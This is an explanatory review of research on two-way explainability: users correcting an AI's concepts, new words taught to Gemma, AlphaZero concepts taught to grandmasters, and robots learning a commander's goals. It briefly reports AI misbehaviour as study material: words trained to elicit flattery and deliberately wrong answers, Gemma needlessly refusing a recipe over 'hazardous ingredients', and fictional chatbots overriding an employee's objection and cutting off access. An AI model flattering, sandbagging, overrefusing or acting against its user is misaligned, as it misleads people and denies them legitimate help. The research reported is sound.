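| Its answer and concepts they could change | 83% | 83% |

Being able to change the concepts added almost nothing on average, partly because more than a third of the people who could never did. Among those who did, accuracy on the sparrows was 86%, significantly better than the 79% for people who saw only the AI's answer. They may have been more motivated, but Bogani and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the gap, because leaving out the people who changed nothing did not affect the result for the emails.

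The concepts themselves probably mattered too, because people can see sparrow concepts such as a striped chest, while some email concepts, such as "time pressure" and "problem alert", are more a matter of opinion. People changed 33% of the sparrow concepts that the model had got wrong and 5% of those it had got right. For the emails, the figures were 22% and 9%, so most of the model's mistakes remained in both cases.

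"Someone is waiting" is more like the email concepts than like a striped chest. But the mail user decides what counts as waiting, which is an advantage over the people in the study, who were trying to match somebody else's idea of time pressure.

Correcting a concept also doesn't help if the model gives it little weight. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025), 12 people with expertise in dermatology worked with a model that diagnosed skin conditions. Seven of them made 93 changes to its concepts, but only 14 of these changed its diagnosis. The concepts mostly became more accurate, but the model's diagnoses did not. The sample is very small, but the result suggests that a model can use the same concepts as a doctor and still combine them differently. A user then needs to correct how the model combines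 concepts (f) as well as the concepts themselves (c), for example by editing rules, as CoExplain allows.

### Telling a language model in words

Users can tell a language model what they mean in their own words, without choosing from a list of concepts, and can introduce an idea for which the system has no label. How much their explanation affects the assistant depends on how it is used. If it stays in the conversation, it affects only the replies that follow. If the assistant saves it in a profile of the user, the assistant can consult it whenever it sorts mail. A developer can also train the model on the explanation, which may change the assistant for other people too.

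Developers commonly train language models on people's choices between two answers, but these choices don't include reasons. Dix and colleagues give the example of a teacher who prefers one of two explanations of a scientific idea because its vocabulary suits middle-school students. The choice alone could just as well mean that the teacher likes shorter answers. Dix and colleagues propose also collecting people's written reasons and looking for recurring preferences and new concepts in them. They present this as a direction for research and don't test it.

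Written reasons are often ambiguous too. "Someone is waiting for me" doesn't settle whether the assistant should include an automatic reminder, or a friend who is waiting but in no hurry. The assistant could ask the user for a better definition, but people often find it easier to judge a case. It could therefore look for messages on which the possible meanings disagree. Suppose it is considering three:

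| Message | Someone is waiting | It asks a question | It comes from a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague: "I'll hold the contract until I hear from you" | Urgent | Not urgent | Urgent |
| Client: "I can't start until you confirm" | Urgent | Not urgent | Not urgent |

If the user calls both messages urgent, only the first meaning fits. If only the colleague's message is urgent, the third fits, and if neither is urgent, the second fits. Two quick answers are enough to identify the right meaning, provided that it is among the three.

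Ross and colleagues find alternative neural networks for the same task by training a series of models, penalizing each for relying on the features that earlier ones used. An expert can then choose the model with the best reasons for its predictions, or look first at the cases on which the models disagree. On images of digits with misleading patches, the second model already ignored the patch, although nobody had marked it.

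But questions take up the user's time. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a paper on concept bottleneck models, notes that the value of a correction depends on which concepts and cases people are asked to check, and it limits how many concepts they can correct for each case. The mail assistant needs a similar limit, since a user who gets a question about every message might as well sort the mail by hand.

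To avoid repeating questions, the assistant can save the answers in a profile. It should let the user read and change this profile, because a mistake there can affect every later decision. *Expedient Assistance and Consequential Misunderstanding* (Weisz, Muller and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the benefits and risks with fictional stories. In one, an office assistant learns about its user from his messages and work, and he can ask what it knows about him. In another, an employee asks a group of company chatbots for help with a programme called "FML". One chatbot interprets this as a kind of leave and approves it despite the employee's objection, and another announces that the company will cut off the employee's computer access. Each chatbot has its own model of the employee and passes on incomplete information, so the employee has no single place to correct the mistake. The stories show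 why it matters that users can find and change the information a system holds about them, though they are not evidence of how often such mistakes happen.

Some evidence suggests that editing helps. Furby and colleagues report that when people changed the values of the concepts used by an earlier system for recommending text documents, their changes improved the accuracy of its recommendations by 20% to 47%. A profile for the mail assistant could work similarly, with entries such as "wants to see tax deadlines at once".

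EluciDebug's principles also apply here. As Teso and colleagues summarise them, a system should act on every correction, show what the correction changed and make it easy to undo. Before saving a new meaning of "urgent", the assistant could list the messages from the past month that would get a different label. The list would also reveal when an entry looks right in the profile but has no effect on the sorting.

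### Can users say what they mean?

All these methods assume that users can give good corrections. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 713 people in two experiments. Participants saw blurred photographs with a box that supposedly showed where an AI had found a face, and had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. In the first experiment, their final boxes covered 76% of the face on average, but coverage was lower in the cases where good corrections would be most useful. It was 62% for hard pictures, compared with 88% for easy ones, and 69% when the AI's box was wrong, compared with 80% when it was right.

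The order in which the AI's mistakes appeared made little difference, which is reassuring for systems that choose the cases themselves. But the AI was fictitious, so the experiments don't show whether these corrections would have improved a real one. The meaning of "urgent" is also harder to point to than a face, which has a definite position.

Even an accurate reason may apply to only one case. Dix and colleagues describe a selection panel that prefers one candidate because of a PhD and many publications, and another because of industrial experience and large grants. Both reasons can be sincere, but a system that turned the first into a general rule would reject the second candidate. One solution is to limit how widely each reason applies, as Query-by-Browsing does by giving a marked cell more influence near its own record.

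A correction can also affect too few cases. Ross and colleagues trained a network on pictures that it could classify by either of two rules, and it always learned the same rule. To make it switch, they had to mark irrelevant pixels in about 1,000 pictures, or 5% of the data. Fifty marked pictures were enough if every training batch included some. In a similar task, Teso and Kersting found that corrections clearly steered a model that tends to use few features, but had little effect on one that spreads its weight over many. A user who corrects how a mail assistant handled one message therefore can't assume that it will treat similar messages differently.

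Some of the explanations users give are wrong. A soft penalty limits the damage, because the training data can outweigh a mistaken mark. Teso and Kersting also suggest giving less weight to corrections from people who aren't experts. Their suggestion makes sense for medical diagnoses, but not for a label like "urgent", which the user defines.

A system can check whether a user's answers are consistent. Dix and colleagues describe FRANK, which uses an approach called skeptical learning. When a user's new label seems to conflict with an earlier one, FRANK shows them the similar earlier case and asks them to reconsider. The user can then change either label or keep both.

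Dix and colleagues would also let the user give a reason for keeping both labels. Suppose the user marks "Let me know about the contract" as urgent, but last week marked "Let me know about lunch" as not urgent. When the assistant shows both messages, the user might reply that the colleague can't continue without an answer about the contract. This reason gives the assistant more information than a separate comment on each message would, because it also implies that the difference in urgency doesn't come from shared features, such as the words "let me know". The paper doesn't test this extension.

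An apparent contradiction isn't always a mistake. The assistant's question may remind the user that tax deadlines are urgent too, or reveal that they have changed their mind since the earlier label. But skeptical learning compares the user's answers only with each other, so it will never question a user who makes the same mistake every time.

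## What can be done when one side lacks the other's concept?

The mail user can explain "urgent" as "someone is waiting for me" because they can put that idea into words and a language model can already recognise it. Communication is harder when one side uses a concept the other lacks. People can't ask about a distinction they have never noticed, and an AI may match a person's word to the nearest concept it has without either side detecting the mismatch.

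*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) starts from the premise that people and machines each have concepts the other lacks. A possible example of a concept that only a machine has comes from AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, which played the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its 37th move in the second game was very different from how top human players usually play, and AlphaGo went on to win. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim suggest that the move came from a general pattern that people had never thought of and still haven't worked out.

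Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim also expect to find differences in concepts that seem to be shared. Researchers found a single unit in a language model whose activity roughly tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". The familiar name makes it easy to assume that the unit responds to what people mean by sentiment, and to stop looking for cases where it doesn't. The word "urgent" misled the mail user in the same way. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim would give the machine's version of a concept its own name, as a reminder that it probably differs from the human one.

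### Why invent new words?

A neologism is a new word for a concept that one side has and the other lacks. People often coin such words, such as "doomscrolling" recently, and languages differ in which concepts they name. Korean has "jeong", an affection that develops only over time and can include some hatred. The English word "affection" doesn't capture either feature.

A useful word leaves out most details but not all of them. Nobody needs a word for the exact position of every chair around a table, while the word "thing" applies to so much that it conveys very little. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim see the same two extremes in research on AI. A record of every calculation in a network is too detailed to help anyone, and a test of its outputs alone reveals too little about how it will behave in the future.

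New words can also combine with old ones. Suppose the user and the mail assistant agree to call the assistant's concept of pushy wording "asappy". The user could then ask for "urgent messages, but not ones that are merely asappy". Having a name for the concept lets the user ask about it and use it in instructions, though it doesn't mean that they understand it.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim doubt that the gap between models' concepts and people's will close by itself as models grow. They point out that changing one meaningless word in a prompt can still alter a model's answer drastically, and that nobody can explain why. They also expect superhuman systems to widen the gap, since people by definition don't yet know how to do what those systems can do. Others think larger models may end up with the same concepts as people, because language models used to struggle to write a coherent paragraph and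 now write good poetry and code.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, conjecture that few or none of the concepts vital to a model's behaviour are "alien" to people. If they are right, the gap is real but rarely matters. They offer no measurements for this, and the evidence is mixed. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found many human chess concepts in the network of AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself and never saw a human game. This shows that very different learners can arrive at many of the same concepts. But larger vision models trained on ImageNet weren't consistently closer to human similarity judgements than smaller ones.

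Existing English words may also be enough to describe a machine's concept, even if the description takes a paragraph. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, survey a fast-growing body of research that describes the parts of language models in this way. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim concede that such a description may always be possible, but think it would often be too cumbersome. Someone without the word "house" would have to describe one every time, and couldn't form "houseboat" or "courthouse". This is a good reason to want new words, but it only shows that the existing vocabulary is inconvenient, which doesn't justify their paper's title.

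### Teaching a language model a new word

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the idea on Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model from Google. A language model turns each word or word fragment into a list of numbers called an embedding. Neologism learning adds one embedding and leaves the rest of the model alone:

1. Freeze all the model's existing parameters.
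2. Add a new word. Its embedding starts as a copy of the embedding of an unrelated word, such as "single".
3. Collect examples of the concept. For flattery, a stronger model answered 700 questions, three times each, under an instruction to flatter the user. The researchers then replaced that instruction with "Give me a ___ answer", with the new word in the gap. They paired each flattering answer with an ordinary one.
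4. Adjust the new embedding until the model is more likely to give answers like the examples than ordinary ones.
5. Ask the model what the new word means.
6. Put its description in place of the word and check whether the behaviour stays the same. Hewitt and colleagues call this plug-in evaluation.

In symbols, step 4 looks for the embedding E that minimises

average of L(x, y⁺, y⁻) over all the examples

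where x is a question containing the new word, y⁺ is the answer that shows the concept, and y⁻ is the ordinary answer. The loss L falls as y⁺ becomes more probable, both in itself and compared with y⁻.

The model behaves exactly as before whenever the new word is absent. This would suit a mail assistant with several users, because one user could teach it a word for messages from people who are waiting, and "urgent" would keep its meaning for the others. But the assistant would keep sorting by "ASAP" until someone added the new word to its instructions.

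The researchers trained words for seven simple concepts and measured how much of the gap each word closed between Gemma's normal behaviour and the examples:

gap closed = (result − normal) / (examples − normal)

Gemma's normal answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the single-sentence examples averaged 1.2. Gemma gave "statement" as a synonym for the new word, and asking for a "statement answer" reduced the average to 7.0 sentences, which closes 86% of the gap (35.9 of 41.7).

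| Concept | New word | Long self-description | Best single synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal to answer | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The new words work, but the 83% for long descriptions supports the view that existing words are enough, at least for these concepts. That isn't surprising, because the examples came from English instructions such as "Be as concise as possible".

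The 83% also overstates how well Gemma described itself. Gemma answered 12 questions about each word, and a stronger model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, turned the answers into an instruction. When Gemma answered questions about the word for overusing "like", many of its answers were full of "like". Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini based its instruction on this habit rather than on anything Gemma said about the word.

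A description can even pass plug-in evaluation while describing something else. The examples of wrong answers came from an instruction to answer incorrectly. The resulting description was an instruction to reply with a random word or a string of characters and to avoid coherent explanations. Such replies score highly for wrongness, which explains the 127%, but a user who read the description would expect gibberish rather than the mistaken answers the word was meant to produce.

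A harder test used a concept with no obvious English name, namely answers that are more probable under a Gemini model than a reference answer is. Gemma produced such answers 28% of the time with five examples in its prompt and 67% of the time with a new word. For short answers, which are easy to describe, the examples worked better than the new word (92% compared with 74%). New words may therefore be most useful for concepts that are hard to describe in ordinary language, though this test covered only one such concept and one small model.

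Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim had tried something similar with an earlier Gemma model. They had it rate its own answers out of 5, then trained a new word on the contrast between its highest-rated and lowest-rated ones. When they asked for "extremely" good answers, with the new word in place of "good", the average rating was 3.8. When they asked for "extremely not" good answers, it was 3.2. Gemma responded to the "extremely not" version of a request for a tiramisu recipe by refusing and warning about hazardous ingredients. The researchers found that refusals were often among its lowest-rated answers. The new word helped them learn something about the model's standards that they would have missed by using the English word "good".

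### Words that work differently on machines

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues asked Gemma for ten synonyms of the new word for single-sentence answers. Gemma's reply gave a made-up etymology, that the word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", and its list included "no", "absence" and "lack".

Although "lack" seemed to have little to do with brevity, the researchers tested it by adding "Give me a lack answer" to their questions. Gemma's answers fell from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8, which closes about 65% of the gap. Its tiramisu recipe, for example, named three ingredients and included an instruction to repeat. The same request cut Gemini-2.5-Flash's median answer from 37 sentences to 4, although Gemini had never encountered the new word.

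Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. People see them as unrelated, but they cause similar behaviour in the machine. Asking for an "unrivaled" answer made Gemma more flattering, and asking for a "tiny" one made it wrong more often, though these effects were weaker, at about a quarter of the gap.

Calling "lack" "machine-only" may be too strong, because the researchers relied on their own sense of English and did not ask people to write "lack answers". Some people might well leave things out too. Both models come from Google, so other companies' models may not share the association.

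Even so, the case shows that a description's plausibility is a poor guide to whether it works. Gemma's explanation of the word was false, yet it led to a synonym that worked. For the word for long answers, Gemma's first synonym was "detailed", which sounds right, but asking for a "detailed answer" made its answers slightly shorter than normal. If the mail assistant described its concept of urgency as "pressing", the user would probably agree, and neither of them would discover the problem with "ASAP". To find it, the user would have to try the word out on some messages.

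### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts in AlphaZero that chess players don't have and tried to teach them to four grandmasters. AlphaZero's superhuman strength might come from sheer computing power, so it doesn't prove that AlphaZero has any such concepts.

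The researchers treat a concept as a direction in AlphaZero's internal representation. They started from positions where two versions of the program, one stronger than the other, preferred different moves, because these probably involve something AlphaZero learned late in training. AlphaZero chooses a move by looking ahead along many possible continuations. For each position, the researchers compared its preferred continuation with worse ones and searched for the simplest direction v that separated them:

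minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ₜ is the network's activity at step t of the preferred continuation, and z⁻ₜ is its activity at the same step of a worse one. The inequality means that the concept is at least as strong in the preferred continuation as in the worse one at every step. The inequality is reversed if AlphaZero's plan is to avoid something. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values in v, favours directions that involve few parts of the network.

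This produced many directions that matched familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so the researchers used two filters:

- **Teachability:** they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right move in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. Training on random positions from AlphaZero's games helped much less. This filter eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.
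- **Novelty:** they kept a direction only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from the network's activity on AlphaZero's games than from its activity on human games. This eliminated another 27.1% of those that remained.

The novelty filter compares games, not players' knowledge. A grandmaster may understand an idea that rarely appears in human games, perhaps because it is too risky to try against a strong opponent under time pressure.

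The four grandmasters had all held world championship titles. Each worked on three or four concepts, usually with four puzzles per concept in each test. They first tried to find the best moves, then saw AlphaZero's preferred continuations for the same puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody named the concepts for them. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

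| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four participants improved. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. That standard error looks too small, because whole-number changes with this pattern imply at least 0.3, so the gain is less certain than reported.

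In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward to provoke a pawn move that weakened the opponent's king, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. Because of that weakness, White could later give up the queen and still have the better position. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before seeing AlphaZero's continuations, and two of four afterwards.

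Chess players already knew the individual ideas in this plan, but their combination surprised the grandmaster. This is better evidence that existing words are enough than that the concept is alien. But the researchers found the concepts very hard to describe. They summarise another concept as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", which wouldn't help anyone choose a move, and they warn that such labels oversimplify. They used examples of good play to teach the concepts without having to describe them first.

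The study's main weakness is that it had no control group. All four players studied the selected concepts, and the researchers compared each player's scores only with that player's earlier ones. Seeing a dozen or more of AlphaZero's answers may simply have encouraged the players to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think top players are less susceptible because they already look for moves that aren't obvious. They describe the study as a proof of concept. A group of grandmasters who studied random positions from AlphaZero's games would have been a useful control, like the one the researchers used for the AI students.

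The scores may also understate what the players learned. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (preprint, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) reports that players in the final test often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose a different one, which counted as wrong. These players may have gained a better mental model of AlphaZero without adopting its way of playing.

AlphaZero learned nothing from the players. Schut and colleagues suggest a more interactive version in which people try their own moves and see how AlphaZero replies. This would help them understand why it rejected their plans, but its concepts would stay the same.

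In *Interpretability Is a Bidirectional Communication Problem*, Ayonrinde (2025) argues that interpretability should include teaching of this kind. In Ayonrinde's view, a good explanation is faithful to the model, understandable to the person and effectively communicated, but researchers who study the internal mechanisms of networks have concentrated on faithfulness. Ayonrinde proposes "concept enrichment", which uses the AI's representations to teach people new and useful concepts, and analyses two forms of it. As their names suggest, Pre-Explanation Learning teaches a concept before the person needs it to understand an explanation, while Mechanistic Socratic Explanation teaches it as part of the explanation. A chess player might solve puzzles on a concept before hearing why AlphaZero chose a move, or work towards the reason through a series of questions. Concept enrichment is more demanding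 than agentic interpretability's usual aim of helping a user understand the AI, because the user also has to learn a new concept.

### A concept or only a trigger?

A user who discovers that the word "lack" makes the model give short answers can trigger that behaviour without knowing what the model associates with the word. Someone who has the concept should also be able to recognise new examples, tell them apart from near misses and combine the concept with other ideas.

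The machine has to meet the same standard, and Gemma's new words meet it only in part. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues trained five of the words in a single sentence pattern. The words closed 101% of the gap in that pattern, but only 75% on average in other wordings and 52% when a request combined two new words. Training with 16 different wordings, including negative ones such as "not a ___ answer", raised the last two figures to 96% and 76%. A word trained in only one sentence pattern is therefore partly a trigger tied to that pattern, and more varied training makes it behave more like an ordinary word.

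*Skill Neologisms* (2026) extends the method from styles of answering to skills. It found that a model could combine separately trained words without further training, as one would expect of real words.

Stronger models may not need a new embedding. When the researchers put ten examples of a new word in the prompt, Gemma closed 46% of the gap on average, but Gemini-2.5-Flash closed 96%. A user of a capable mail assistant might only have to write "by asappy I mean messages like these" and paste in ten of them. The assistant would then have to save the examples in that user's profile.

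There is less evidence that people gain concepts. The neologism experiments measured success by counting words and sentences or by having AI models judge the answers, so they don't show whether people who read Gemma's descriptions could recognise a new example. The grandmasters did better on positions they had never seen, which takes more than memorising a few moves. But every puzzle in the final test illustrated a concept they had just studied, so a player who had merely learned to prefer surprising moves could have improved too.

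The final test could include positions that resemble the taught ones but where the ordinary move is best. A player who has the concept should recognise that it doesn't apply there, while one who has only learned to prefer surprising moves will make more mistakes.

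## Do two-way systems work when people use them?

An experiment that tests two-way explainability as a whole needs real participants, a system that changes in response to them, and a measure of what each side has learned. Few experiments have all three, and their results are easy to misread. Suppose the mail user can predict the assistant's labels better after a week of correcting them. The user may have learned how the assistant works, or the assistant may have come to match the user's own idea of "urgent" so closely that the user had little left to learn.

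### An early mail sorter

Teso and colleagues describe explanatory debugging as the first framework to make explicit use of explanations in interactive machine learning. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues tested it in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (2015), using EluciDebug, the mail classifier whose word weights users can change. They gave 77 people with little or no programming experience half an hour to teach EluciDebug to separate hockey messages from baseball messages. It started with five labelled messages on each sport and 1,185 unlabelled ones. Forty participants saw explanations and could add, remove or reweight words, while the other 37 saw no explanations and could only label messages.

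The people with explanations removed seven of the classifier's ten starting words on average and added about 35 of their own. They labelled only 47 messages, compared with 182 in the other group, but their classifiers had a higher F1 score (0.85 compared with 0.77). This advantage depended on limiting the classifier to a short list of words. When the researchers retrained the classifiers on every word in the labelled messages, the group that had only labelled messages did better (0.94 compared with 0.87), because it had supplied almost four times as many examples. Correcting a classifier's reasons seems to be most useful when examples are scarce.

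Participants then had to say how a similar classifier would sort messages about swimming and tennis, and why. Those who had seen explanations scored 15.8 out of 24, and the others scored 10.4. Most of the difference came from words with no obvious connection to the topic. Neither group did well on questions about the classifier's preference for the larger folder.

The first group could also see a list of the classifier's important words during this test, so their score partly reflects whether they could read the list. Because they had both explanations and a better way to make corrections, the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

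### Robot scouts and their commander

*In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) avoided that problem by varying only the explanations. In its computer game, a human commander sends three robot scouts across a dangerous map. The scouts have four goals: to arrive quickly, investigate suspicious devices, explore the map and collect gold. Only the commander knows how much each goal counts, as percentages that add up to 100. The scouts start by giving each goal 25%.

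When the scouts need guidance, each one proposes a route, and the commander accepts or rejects it. The scouts then update their estimate of the weights and move, even if the commander rejected their proposals, so the commander can't steer them directly.

Yuan and colleagues keep track of three sets of weights:

- V_U, the commander's true weights
- V_UinM, the scouts' estimate of the commander's weights
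- V_MinU, the commander's estimate of what the scouts currently believe

Suppose devices really count for 70%, the scouts' estimate has reached 40%, and the commander thinks it is still 25%. The scouts' estimate is off by 30 points, and the commander's guess about their estimate is off by 15. Two-way communication should reduce both errors, so that the scouts learn what the commander wants and the commander can tell how much they have learned.

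The scouts interpret each reply in two ways. The literal reading assumes that the commander tends to accept routes that serve the important goals:

P(accept) = exp(β θ·f₁) / (exp(β θ·f₁) + exp(β θ·f₀))

Here θ is a possible set of weights, f₁ is the expected result on the four goals if the team includes the proposed route, and f₀ is the expected result if it doesn't. β sets how reliably the commander picks the better option. Suppose a detour costs 2 points on time and gains 4 on devices, and β is 1. If time and devices each count for 25%, the detour gains 0.5 points overall, and under this model the commander has a 62% chance of accepting it. If devices count for 70% and time for 10%, the detour gains 2.6 points, and the chance rises to 93%. When the commander accepts, the scouts therefore give more weight to devices.

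The pragmatic reading also considers the replies that the commander could have sent but didn't. If someone says they like warm coffee, the listener assumes they don't like it hot, because they would have said so. With three routes to accept or reject, the commander has eight possible replies, and the scouts assume that a helpful commander will choose one that moves their estimate close to the truth:

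P(reply) ∝ exp(−β₂ ‖θ + g(reply) − θ*‖²)

Here θ is the scouts' current estimate, g(reply) is the change that the reply would cause under the literal reading, and θ* is the true weights. In a simpler case with two routes, suppose the four possible replies would move the scouts' estimate for devices to 30%, 50%, 60% or 80%. If the commander chooses the reply that moves it to 50%, the true figure is probably between 40% and 55%, because outside that range another reply would have brought the scouts closer. The scouts don't know θ*, so they substitute their estimate after the literal update, then adjust that estimate once more.

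The experiment compared three groups of 45 students. One group saw only the proposed routes. Another also saw a brief reason, for example that a route was among the best for saving time. The last group saw a full explanation as well, which described what the scout would give up and how its estimate of the goals was changing. The scouts learned the same way in all three groups.

Yuan and colleagues measured how well the scouts had learned by comparing the scouts' ranking of the goals with the true one. They used Kendall's correlation, which is the share of pairs of goals in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for a random one.

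| | Routes only | Brief reasons | Full explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall's correlation | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Pairs in the right order, if there are no ties | 60% | 70% | 75% |
| Average playing time (minutes) | 20.8 | 22.5 | 32.3 |

The scouts learned significantly more from people who saw explanations, and this difference appeared within the first quarter of the game. Since the robots were the same, the explanations must have led people to give more informative replies. This strongly supports a central claim of two-way explainability, that explaining the machine to users helps them explain things to it. But even with full explanations, the scouts' ranking was far from perfect.

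Full explanations took people about ten minutes longer than brief ones and did not significantly improve what the scouts learned, but they did help people understand the scouts. From the middle of the game onwards, people with full explanations estimated the scouts' beliefs more accurately than either of the other groups. People with brief reasons did better than people who saw only routes, but only at the end. People who saw only routes didn't improve at all.

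Yuan and colleagues conclude that explanations can improve how people interact with robots without improving their perception of how well the robots have understood them. Brief reasons were enough for people to give good replies but gave them a poorer idea of what the scouts had learned. This finding is about how accurate people's estimates were, not whether they felt understood. Trust in the scouts didn't differ between the groups, perhaps because the scouts always reached their destination eventually.

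Full explanations may have failed to improve the replies because people were already busy with the map and three scouts. Yuan and colleagues also suggest that a rough understanding may be enough to choose among eight replies. If so, detailed explanations could be more useful in a system that lets people answer in their own words.

The experiment has some weaknesses. The researchers left out 13 people whose alignment scores were outliers, which is risky because it selects participants by their results. They also didn't pair human commanders with scouts that use only the literal reading, so it's unclear how much the pragmatic reading helped. The researchers gave the commanders their weights, whereas the mail user has to work out what "urgent" means while explaining it.

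### Editing the AI's rules

CoExplain lets people rewrite the decision tree that explains the neural network, so they can give much more detailed feedback than yes or no. The system therefore has to translate between the network and the tree in both directions.

Chen and colleagues turn the network into a tree by training the tree to copy the network's predictions, right or wrong. In their study, the trees agreed with the networks on about 97% of cases, so people were mostly editing the networks' real reasons.

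To turn an edited tree back into a network, CoExplain gives each test in the tree two neurons, one for "true" and one for "false". Suppose a user writes that people with more than 13 years of education who work more than 36 hours a week have a high income. If p and q are 1 when the two tests are true and 0 when they are false, another neuron computes

p AND q = max(0, p + q − 1)

This gives 1 if both tests are true and 0 otherwise. When several paths through the tree lead to the same answer, the network adds up their values and limits the total to 1, which works like "or". The neurons for the tests switch on gradually so training can adjust the thresholds. The network also has spare neurons that do nothing at first but let training add new rules.

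The user can then ask the AI to improve the rules. In the cautious version, only the thresholds may change, so 36 hours might become 38, and the user can lock any threshold. In the bolder version, the AI can also add, remove or rearrange tests. Training minimises a loss with three parts:

L = L_data + λ_b L_behaviour + λ_t L_topology

L_data penalises wrong answers on the data, and L_behaviour penalises predictions that differ from those of the user's tree. L_topology is meant to keep the new tree similar in shape to the user's, as measured by the number of edits needed to turn one into the other. Training can't use this count directly, so an extra model learns to estimate it from the network's parameters. The user sets the λs with two sliders, which control how far the AI may depart from the user's rules.

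Chen and colleagues divided 43 people from a university into three groups. Fifteen could only read the AI's rules, 14 could edit them by hand, and 14 used CoExplain. Everyone worked on predicting incomes, house prices and heart disease. To make sure people and the AI would disagree, the researchers split the data for each task, for example into men and women or older and newer houses. The AI learned from one part, and participants received guideline rules based on the other.

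For each task, participants predicted the AI's output on 20 cases, first without the rules on screen and then with them. The table shows how often they were right.

| Task | Read-only | Editable | CoExplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, without rules | 66.6% | 80.6% | 81.4% |
| Income, with rules | 77.1% | 87.5% | 91.9% |
| House prices, without rules | 61.6% | 82.5% | 80.6% |
| House prices, with rules | 61.9% | 89.6% | 87.6% |
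| Heart disease, without rules | 60.5% | 89.2% | 84.4% |
| Heart disease, with rules | 74.4% | 92.8% | 93.9% |

Both groups that could edit did significantly better than the read-only group, and they didn't differ significantly from each other. They also felt they understood the AI's decisions better.

Editing changed the AI as well. These figures are averages over the three tasks:

| | Read-only | Editable | CoExplain |
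|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the AI's original kind of data | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |
| Accuracy on the guideline kind of data | 49.5% | 71.4% | 75.7% |
| Edits separating the AI's rules from the guidelines | 13.74 | 3.13 | 6.64 |
| Changes made by the user | none | 14.05 | 9.00 |
| Editing time (minutes) | none | 7.18 | 3.36 |

People who edited by hand made the AI 19 percentage points less accurate on the kind of data it was built for. CoExplain recovered about half of this loss and took less than half the time. The gains on the guideline data look even larger, but the interface's overall effect on this measure was not significant, and results varied a lot between tasks. The evidence is stronger that editing brought the rules closer to the guidelines, because that difference was significant.

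In a simulation, the AI needed 148 labelled cases to match the effect of editing the heart disease rules in CoExplain. The researchers estimated that labelling these would take a person about 16 minutes. The simulated labels all followed the guideline rules perfectly, so a real person might need to label more. As with EluciDebug, explaining a reason to the AI was quicker than giving it enough examples to infer the reason.

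### Did people learn, or did the machine move?

Chen and colleagues attribute the better predictions to the "generation effect", people's tendency to learn material better when they produce it themselves. But the people who could edit were largely predicting what their own rules would do. One of them explained, "I know the rule well because I created it." Someone who learned nothing about the original AI could still predict the edited one by following their own reasoning. The read-only group, by contrast, had to predict an AI that had learned from different data than the guidelines they had just studied.

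Without the rules on screen, the editors were already 14 to 29 percentage points ahead, which fits this account. Showing the rules again raised accuracy by an average of 8 points in the read-only group, 6 in the editable group and 9 in the CoExplain group. The editors had less room to improve, but there's little sign that writing rules made people better at using an explanation when they saw one.

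There is some evidence that the participants who used CoExplain really learned. They predicted the AI's decisions about as well as people who had written every rule themselves, even though they had to keep track of changes the AI had made to their rules. One participant didn't see at first why the AI gave so little weight to age, but later accepted that age wasn't a strong factor. But participants accepted about 90% of the AI's suggestions, and they could use the sliders to keep those suggestions close to what they had written. Another participant agreed with the AI without much understanding, noticing that it kept rejecting age and deciding that "maybe I should just follow the AI and see".

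Two additions to the experiment would help. The researchers could give each set of rules to someone who hadn't written it, and compare how well that person and the rule-writer predict the same AI. If the rule-writer does better, writing the rules probably helped. The researchers could also ask the rule-writers to predict the unedited AI. Accurate predictions would show that they had learned how the AI worked before the edits brought it closer to their own thinking.

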